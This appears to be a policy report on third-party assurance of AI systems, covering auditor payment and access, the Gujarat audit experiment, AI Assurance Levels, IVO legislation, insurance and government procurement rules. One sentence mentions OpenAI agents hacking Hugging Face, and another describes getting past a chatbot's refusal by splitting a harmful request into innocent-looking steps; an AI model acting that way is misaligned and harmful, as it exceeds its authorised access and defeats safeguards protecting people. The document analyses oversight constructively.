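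An assessor's access to a system can matter more than its financial independence from the developer. Suppose a system has a serious flaw. An assessor with no ties to the developer can only send the system prompts and read its answers, so it has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, which it would always report. A second assessor, paid by the developer, can examine everything and has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, but would report it only half the time. The public therefore has a 30% chance of hearing about the flaw from the first assessor and a 45% chance from the second. Someone who considered only conflicts of interest would choose the first, less useful assessor. The best fix would be to keep the second assessor's access but have someone other than the developer pay it.

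Whoever controls publication decides whether outsiders learn what an assessor found. Brundage and colleagues report that most AI assessments take place under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes don't disclose who the assessors were. A developer that can veto publication can block only the unfavorable reviews. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different rule, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, and they would have to say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

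Someone with authority can overrule an assessor by changing the assessor's finding or by going ahead despite it. Going ahead can be legitimate, and it leaves the finding on record, as with the FedRAMP reviewers' doubts about GCC High. If an official or a client can edit the finding, later readers can't tell whether anyone had doubts.

### An inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

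OpenAI's free credits let METR do far more analysis than a nonprofit might have paid for. They were not a fee, and METR couldn't keep them as profit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power for their work, and a developer can supply its own models more cheaply than anyone else. But if METR needs similar help for its next inquiry, OpenAI can decide whether to give it.

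Even if METR had paid full price, using a related model for the analysis might mean overlooking the same things as the model under investigation, or describing that model's behaviour too favourably. METR could reduce this risk by repeating a random sample of the analysis with another company's model and having people read the cases where the results differ. A developer could remove some of the financial pressure by committing a fixed amount of credit before the inquiry starts, with no right to withdraw it.

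### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's conclusion also depends on what the auditor had to assume. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit of a leading AI developer left unchecked. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself, including that it is hiding nothing |
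| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, samples of test logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any process or decision | That the monitoring and the hardware work as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
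| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and separate audit teams | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness, and that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose a company that reported only its best results, but they wouldn't reveal a model the company had trained in secret.

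AAL-3 auditors look for secret models by accounting for a company's computing power. If the company can't explain what its machines were doing for a month, it may have run a training job it didn't disclose. AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and determined company, or a country, is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think this level might be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

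In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as achievable immediately, AAL-2 as achievable within months, AAL-3 as at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October work at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its length and its use of interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but METR couldn't rerun the company's tests.

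Auditors working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that a system is safe. The levels apply to companies that build frontier models, so a clinic couldn't learn from even an excellent AAL-3 report on one of them how often a chatbot built on that company's model gives unsafe medical advice.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure their air and water pollution and report to the state pollution board. The plants chose and paid these auditors. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some never took them.

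*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in changing this audit system. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

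Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Technical staff from independent agencies then repeated the readings for a random 20% of the audits, using the same equipment and procedures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), auditors in the comparison group weren't told that anyone might recheck their work.

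Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was "largely corrupted", with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file false readings, according to Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*. Pollution from the plants also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

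An 80% drop in false reports can make a pass much more informative. Suppose half of all plants obey the limit and always pass, and auditors under the old system also pass 60% of the plants that break it. A pass then raises the chance that a plant is obeying the limit from 50% to about 63%. If the share of violators that pass falls by 80%, to 12%, a pass raises that chance to 89%.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from random assignment, the rechecks or the accuracy bonus. The researchers didn't test reforms that copy only some of these changes, such as pooling the fees without rechecking audits, so the results may not apply to them.

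### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their own assessors and want results on the right side of a threshold. Anthropic's statement that its speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2 is much like a reading just under a pollution limit. The resemblance is a reason to check such figures, but it doesn't show that anyone has falsified them.

The main difference is what the auditors measure. Two honest technicians using the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney, so a large gap suggests that one report is false, but honest assessors of a medical chatbot may disagree because they define "unsafe" differently. A regulator could still recheck the parts of an AI audit that have repeatable answers by having a second team run the same questions on the same saved version of the model. Rechecking a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable would be harder,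 and paying a bonus for getting it right would be harder still.

Random rechecks work better in a large market, where each auditor files many reports. With a 20% recheck rate, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An AI auditor might complete only three large audits in a year. If all three were false, the chance would be 49%, so a regulator would have to recheck a larger share of AI audits to deter auditors equally well.

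Assigning auditors at random requires enough auditors who can do the same job. Few people can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and some of them have worked for the developer being audited. A developer may also object to opening its systems to an auditor it has never met. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where small teams under strict confidentiality rules read a rival's secrets in a controlled room.

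The auditors in Gujarat reported to a pollution board that already regulated the plants, which probably helps explain why the plants cut their emissions. An honest report about an AI system can reduce harm only if a buyer, a regulator or the developer acts on it.

### Whether a third-party certificate is enough

A buyer can rely on a safety certificate only if a competent outsider examined the system, had no reason to lie and found it safe. AI certificates often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, though people who want outside checks sometimes argue as though a certificate were enough.

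Independent validation requires an assessor who would report a failure. Auditors in Gujarat fell badly short of this, even though they were formally third parties and the state could decertify inaccurate ones. Their reports were more honest under different incentives.

Assessors can validate a safety claim only if they know what to look for, and there is no detailed, widely accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. In a letter to California's legislature, technology trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". These groups had an interest in avoiding compulsory audits, and the shortage is partly due to a lack of demand. Even so, if a regulator requires certificates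 before anyone can audit well, the certificates will be poor.

An accurate audit can still mislead if the auditor examined the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Auditors may examine a company's flagship product while a riskier internal version has fewer safeguards. They may find the public service secure while a thief could copy the model from the training computers and run it without safeguards. Or they may test components separately and miss dangers that arise when they are combined, as when a chatbot refuses a harmful request until another program splits it into innocent-looking steps.

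New York City's 2021 law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools shows how a narrow scope can weaken an audit regime. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law seems to cover too little to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass while unfairly rejecting people with disabilities. An honest auditor can't fix either problem, because both arise before the audit begins.

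A certificate's finding may no longer hold once the developer changes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a different model.

An independent validator needs somebody to act when it refuses a certificate. If a system can stay on sale without one, developers of unsafe systems may not apply. A certificate can still help buyers choose, but only if they notice when one is missing and are willing to buy a different system.

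A laboratory can give a clinic good evidence about a chatbot by testing a fixed version of it on secret questions for a stated use.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several American laws and bills would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or systems. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit Fathom, their main advocate, argues that government should set the outcomes it wants and expert organisations should compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. The company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the authority that sets the standard would all be separate. Fathom also argues that private experts can revise their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

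AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the main objection, which is that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment. Competition between assessors improves quality when the customer wants accuracy, but can reduce it when the customer wants a certificate.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most demanding of the plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and it was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would require "very large" developers to hire licensed IVOs, meaning those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending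 would need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. The company selling the clinic's chatbot would probably fall below both sets of thresholds.

The IVOs would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. "Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a new model's benefits as well as its dangers, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. A developer that knew their views could choose the more optimistic IVO.

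To counter an IVO's financial incentive to please its client, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke the IVO's licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million in future fees and a softened report would keep a client worth $3 million. An IVO that cared only about money would soften the report if the chance of losing its licence were below 15%. Catastrophes are rare, so many bad assessments might go undetected without the random rechecks used in Gujarat. The rule also gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable problem, which would protect its licence but could make the serious warnings harder to notice.

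King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it doesn't write technical standards into law. The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (BillTrack50). It would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, so states could lose the power to require stricter audits.

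Connecticut has begun on a smaller scale, with a multiyear pilot. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. The pilot lets the state see whether certified systems cause less harm before it commits to the idea. But with at most five IVOs and perhaps few serious incidents, the state may have trouble telling whether an IVO's good record is due to strict standards or luck.

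### What California enacted

The legislature's record, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lists California's SB 813 as law from 9 September 2026, under the name Chapter 179. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also reports that the governor signed it. AI Frontiers says that the bill "failed this session", but the part that failed was a shield from lawsuits, which AI Frontiers was mainly discussing. Legislators removed that shield before the bill passed.

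By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

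The final law also narrowed what the audits cover. An earlier version defined them as checks of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, effectiveness, reliability or security. The enacted version defines them as checks of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A company could therefore pass by following the right procedures, without anyone measuring how often its model fails. IVOs must also have expertise in assessing risk, but the law lets developers decide whether to ask for more than a check of their controls and processes.

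OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. That is a real burden for companies that sell in many markets, although the agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The agency must also state on its website that publishing criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any AI system. NHS England gave a similar disclaimer about its registry, but the Royal College of Physicians still called the registry "NHS-approved".

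An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, and requires the lead auditor to sign the result. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve audits.

### How a liability shield changes the incentives

The first AI version of SB 813 would have let the developer of a certified model defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified (an affirmative defence). Legislators later weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

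These differences affect how much a developer will spend on safety. Suppose a system has a 10% chance each year of causing $200 million in harm, and courts make the developer pay for half of it on average, because some victims can't prove their case. The developer expects to pay $10 million a year. A new safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of harm and save the developer $5 million, so the developer has a financial reason to buy it. The table shows what happens if the developer already has a certificate that doesn't require the safeguard. The shares of surviving claims are illustrative.

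| Effect of the certificate in court | Share of claims that still succeed | What the safeguard saves the developer | Does it pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $5 million | Yes |
| Relevant evidence | 90% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | $2 million | No |
| Complete defence | 0% | Nothing | No |

In the last two rows, the developer skips a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. The people it injures would bear more of the harm and recover less of the cost.

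The same shield can improve safety if the certificate has demanding requirements. Suppose the safeguard costs $7 million. Under ordinary liability, the developer wouldn't buy it, because it would save only $5 million. But if an IVO required the safeguard for a certificate that gave a complete defence, the developer would avoid the whole $10 million in liability, and would gain as long as the certificate itself cost less than $3 million. The best argument for a shield is that it can draw developers into a voluntary scheme and make them do more than the courts would.

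The argument depends on the IVO being strict, but the shield gives developers a reason to look for a lenient one. If two IVOs offer the same legal protection and only one requires the $7 million safeguard, the developer saves $7 million by choosing the other. A stronger shield makes a lenient certificate more valuable. A legislature that wants to offer strong protection should therefore either not let developers choose their IVO, or let courts disregard a certificate when the IVO missed something it should have found.

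IVOs might want protection as well. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included a liability shield for them, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Without a shield, a small organisation might refuse to assess a company whose failure could cost billions. But a shield might leave both the developer and its assessor with little to lose from a bad certificate, unless the licensing authority was willing to act.

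### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer would still pay, but it couldn't choose its auditor or reward a lenient one with more work. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to direct payment, and Anthropic's proposals to legislators mention pooled funding, so the idea has some support from a company it would apply to.

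The main weakness is that developers would choose whether to join and pay the fees. Those who expect a good result have the most reason to join, and those whose systems most need checking may stay away. Government could change this by buying only from members. The clearinghouse would also concentrate power in one body. If it accredited poor auditors, or if a president pressed it to favour certain companies, developers and buyers would have no alternative. Recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, according to the proposal.

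On the evidence, this is still the most promising way to arrange payment, provided the clearinghouse also rechecks a good share of the audits. Auditors would separately need a contract or law that gives them access to a developer's systems.

### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a better reason to be accurate than an assessor who earns the same fee whether or not the assessment is right. It can charge a careless developer more, demand safeguards or refuse cover. The Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer can sometimes justify safety measures that no single customer would pay for. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street benefits more than the homeowner does.

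*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why AI is hard to insure. Insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies, and they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. A single fault could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas insurance works best when losses are mostly unrelated. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, similar to the one for American nuclear power.

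An insurance policy's payout limit also reduces the insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year, so it wouldn't insist on the safeguard. Insurance may therefore work better for medical chatbots, which could produce a steady stream of claims, than for the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses. But an insurer considers only the harm it would have to pay for, which leaves out harm to patients that nobody can trace to the chatbot.

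### The UK's assurance roadmap

The British government has concentrated on training and organising assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new ways to test AI. This approach addresses the shortage of competent assessors, which every other arrangement described here must also solve, and avoids forcing companies to buy assessments that nobody can yet do well.

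But a better-trained assessor still depends on the client for work and access. The roadmap does not generally require systems to be checked, so it relies on buyers to request checks. A hospital that can satisfy its managers by choosing a supplier from the NHS registry may see no reason to pay for a check as well.

### Government testing under Executive Order 14409

Government can also do the testing itself. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), models that reach a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers to give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies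 that run critical infrastructure.

Government testers don't need the developer's fees, and they know about real attacks that private assessors may never hear of. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it. Thirty days is short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, but a team with a ready-made test for one kind of ability can work faster than one that has to interpret a company's research records.

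The main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. No expert outside the process can catch a mistake. The public also can't tell why a model wasn't designated. It may have been weak, the threshold may have been high, or its developer may not have taken part. Even a correct result would cover only cyber abilities, so a hospital told that a model was "not covered" would be wrong to treat this as a finding that the model was safe.

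The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their agreements restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, and many of their staff can already handle classified material. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and also buys AI models for military use. So they could independently assess a developer's claim more easily than the department's own reasons for wanting the model.

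## Practices that keep an assurance from acting as permission

Clearinghouses and licensed verifiers may take years to arrive, but in the meantime a buyer can change how its own staff respond to a safety assurance. Most of the evidence for the practices below comes from cases that went wrong without them. That is weaker evidence than an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but most of the practices cost little to adopt.

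### Better records

The easiest practice is to write beside every claim who checked it and how. An official who copies "clinically safe" from a brochure into a purchasing file would have to add something like "seller's own test, version 3, 2,100 questions, graded by an AI judge". This keeps the details that disappeared when suppliers' declarations became an "NHS-approved" list. It also lets readers see when claims in a brochure, a system card and a form all rest on the same test. Each note takes a few minutes, plus some waiting for the seller to answer questions. Evolv called its tester "fully independent", so the note should also state who paid for the test, who designed it and who could edit the report.

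Buyers should also keep separate records of what reviewers learned (the finding), what they advise (the recommendation), and what an official chose and why (the decision). Suppose officials authorise 100 systems. Reviewers were satisfied with 70 of them, of which 90% are secure. They had serious doubts about the other 30, of which 40% are secure, but officials authorised these anyway to avoid disruption, as happened with GCC High. A buyer who sees only "authorised" should think a system is 75% likely to be secure, while one who can also read the finding knows whether to use 90% or 40%.

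Recording the reviewers' finding separately from the official's decision exposes officials who overrule their experts, so officials may press reviewers to soften a finding. Reviewers can make this harder by filing the finding before the official sees it.

The record of the decision should name an official who accepts the unknown risks as well as the known ones. "Some residual risk remains" is too vague for anyone to accept. If the record instead reads "nobody has measured how often this version leaves out a medical condition", the official knows what she is accepting and her successor knows what to find out. Naming an official also prevents each office from assuming that another one dealt with safety. The main drawback is excessive caution, because people may blame an official for a bad approval but never for a harmful delay, so the record should also estimate the harm from waiting. US federal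 agencies have a related duty to publicly report and justify any waiver of the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, according to the National Law Review.

### Limits on use

Agencies moved their email to GCC High during a review that took nearly five years. A rule against using a system before its review is decided would have prevented that, but people who could benefit from a good system would have had to wait.

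A capped pilot is a compromise in which the buyer fixes the number of users, the tasks and an end date, after which access stops automatically. The cap limits the harm and the dependence that later makes withdrawal difficult. The safest pilots run the system silently, as Mass General Brigham did when it recorded sepsis scores without showing them to clinicians. A pilot must also measure the failures that matter. New York's subway trial of weapons scanners counted false alarms but couldn't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

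Officials should authorise specific uses of a model rather than the model itself. "Staff may use ChatGPT" could cover both drafting a newsletter and summarising a disability claim, but good newsletters are little evidence that the model summarises claims well. An authorisation that names the task, the users and the human checks makes it harder to treat a security approval as evidence of accuracy. An agency with 200 uses can't review each one from scratch, but it can group similar uses and reuse most of the evidence within each group.

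An authorisation should also end on a stated date, or sooner if the seller changes the model or connects it to new data. Suppose a seller updates its model four times a year and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one serious fault is about 19% after one year and 46% after three. Re-running an old test after each update takes much less work than designing a new one, although the old test may miss faults in new features.

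Expiry helps only if use stops when nobody renews the authorisation. If staff can no longer work without the system, an official will probably renew the authorisation whatever the evidence shows. The agency therefore needs to prepare a way to withdraw before deployment. In the earlier example, switching products after deployment would cost $40 million, so an agency should switch only if it thought a $100 million security flaw was more than 40% likely. If it spends $2 million at the outset on exporting its data regularly and keeping an alternative ready, and this cuts the later cost of switching to $15 million, the threshold falls to 15%. An agency that thinks a flaw is 20% likely then has reason to switch. If the product turns out to be sound, the agency will have spent the $2 million on preparations it didn't need.

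### The buyer's own test

A contract can give the buyer the right to test a system on its own cases before purchase and after each update. This guards against a seller that trained its system on the test questions, and against a good average that hides poor results for a particular group. Epic's first sepsis model did much better at some hospitals than at others, so a hospital had to test it to learn how well it worked for its own patients. The buyer's staff have to write the questions and grade the answers, and keep the questions from the seller if they want to reuse them.

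### Disclaimers and refusals to certify

Many institutions attach a warning to a status and hope readers notice both. NHS England did this with its registry, and FedRAMP did it with the cover report on GCC High. In both cases the status spread further than the warning. We can't tell from these cases how often disclaimers fail, because a buyer who reads one and acts sensibly attracts no attention. An institution could find out by showing its listing to 50 buyers, half with the warning at the foot of the page and half with it beside each supplier's name, and asking them what the listing means.

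A disclaimer is easy to ignore because the buyer can use the status in the same way whether or not they heed it. The warning would have more effect as a required step in the purchase. If a hospital's purchasing system rejected any order without the hospital's own safety case attached, a manager could hardly overlook that NHS England hadn't supplied one.

An institution that evaluates AI systems can also decline to designate any of them as safe. When Britain launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not setting out "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated both points and added that its evaluations weren't comprehensive and that its feedback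 to companies came without any warranty of accuracy. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the renaming, explains that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

The institute doesn't appear to have withdrawn this position or recently restated it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes tests that help companies strengthen safeguards and make deployment decisions, and doesn't mention certificates.

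Refusing to issue a designation is more effective than issuing a warning because no one can cite a designation that doesn't exist. But people can still treat having been tested as if it were a designation. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that buyers may at first have found the institute reassuring because it would show them which models had been through government-led tests, though models that do badly have been through the tests too.

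Refusing to give a verdict also leaves buyers with less information. The institute keeps its detailed methods confidential and publishes only some of its results, so a hospital without AI experts gets no verdict and too little evidence to reach its own. The institute can refuse partly because no sale depends on its verdict, whereas many sales depend on FedRAMP's.

The institute couldn't easily become a certifier even if the science improved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set requirements for firms that assess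 AI, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. The certificate would apply to the assessor and not to any AI system. Buyers would still have to read the assessor's findings, because a system could be bad even if the firm that assessed it was good.

### Two sets of US buying rules

US federal agencies buy AI under two 2025 memos from Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) set general rules in April. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) added rules in December for large language models, which must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

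| | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems and services, except common commercial products with AI embedded in them | Any large language model an agency buys, however it plans to use the model |
| Testing | Agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" | No separate duty to test |
| Vendor documents | Enough to complete an impact assessment for high-impact uses | At least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to send feedback |
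| Existing contracts | The rules apply once an agency renews or extends a contract after September 2025 | Agencies should amend contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them |
| Expiry of the rules | None stated | December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |

M-25-22 includes several of the practices described above. An agency that conducts an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. That data should closely resemble the data the system will process in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. The contract must give the agency enough access and time for the evaluation. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

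The wording allows weaker checks. An agency may let the vendor do the testing if the agency monitors it closely and gets results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The exemption for common commercial products also covers new AI features in office software that staff already use, which are one of the easiest ways for AI to enter an agency without a decision. Agencies must issue an authorisation to operate before deployment, but that decision mainly concerns information security.

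M-26-04 depends more on what vendors write. An agency must obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies, but a vendor could supply all four minimum items without reporting any test of neutrality, because OMB says only that cards "often" include evaluation scores. An agency may ask for more, such as the methods and results of bias tests, though the vendor would still have run those tests itself. OMB also wants agencies to make the requirements material to payment. That helps an agency end the contract if a vendor won't correct a violation, and might help the government seek penalties for a false claim.

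In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 allows vendors to evaluate themselves. The AI industry develops many of the benchmarks, and companies can tune their models to score well on them. Hickok also expects the documents to be generic because OMB set no minimum level of detail. She notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". She calls the wording on existing contracts "a massive loophole" because most of the leading developers already had contracts. She would suspend the contract of any provider that doesn't comply.

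Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged OMB to require independent evaluation, so she has a position to defend. The memos mostly support her criticism, with two qualifications. She writes that M-25-22 requires independent evaluation, but its text lets agencies rely on closely monitored vendor tests. M-26-04 is also stricter about existing contracts than M-25-22, which exempts them until renewal. Still, if an agency signed a three-year contract in November 2025 with no option to extend it, and found amendment impracticable, the contract would outlast M-26-04 without ever having to comply with it.

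Neither memo binds national security systems, so agencies could follow both without answering Senator Warren's questions about Grok on classified networks.

### What vendors wrote on the GovAI FactSheet

Vendor documents could be a reasonable basis for a purchase if they contained evidence, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they do. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments and other public bodies, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet and keeps a searchable registry of the completed forms. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data, performance and bias, and more than 300 public organisations have used it.

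The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 for how much the vendor had disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

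The forms were no better at reporting performance. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some vendors gave numbers but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products or repeat a test. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer may well want that figure, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

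The interviews help explain the gaps. Because the coalition publishes the forms, vendors treated them partly as advertising, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried that competitors would use public records laws to learn their methods. Many had built their products on another company's model and couldn't answer questions about its training data. The coalition's review mainly checked that forms were complete.

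Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet can't serve as an evaluation by itself, and they advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate only on vendors' answers. They think it is useful for starting a conversation. An official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The scores measure disclosure, so a vendor with a poor form may have a good product. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, so they saw closely how people used the form but were less detached from it.

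A city could avoid part of the problem by asking the vendor for a short public form and a confidential file of test results. The vendor would have less reason to worry about competitors seeing the results, and the city would be able to check them.

### A city buys a benefits assistant

Suppose a city wants an online assistant to answer residents' questions about benefits. The seller makes four claims. The first three are modelled on answers that Kuehnert and colleagues found in real FactSheets. An official records the status of each claim before anyone discusses the price.

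| Seller's claim | Who checked it, and how | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "90% of answers are accurate" | The seller, on questions it hasn't shared | Unvalidated |
| "Trained on public government webpages" | Nobody outside the company, and the seller hasn't listed the pages or their dates | Unvalidated |
| "Human review prevents bias" | Nobody, and residents would see each answer before any reviewer did | Unvalidated, and doubtful for live answers |
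| "Our data security meets a recognised standard" | An audit firm the seller paid, whose report the city has read | Third-party assessment of security, with no evidence about the answers |

The city then collects 300 past enquiries and removes the personal details. Two caseworkers separately grade the assistant's answers, which takes 40 hours in total at four minutes per answer. They count an error as serious if it could cause a resident to miss a deadline or lose money.

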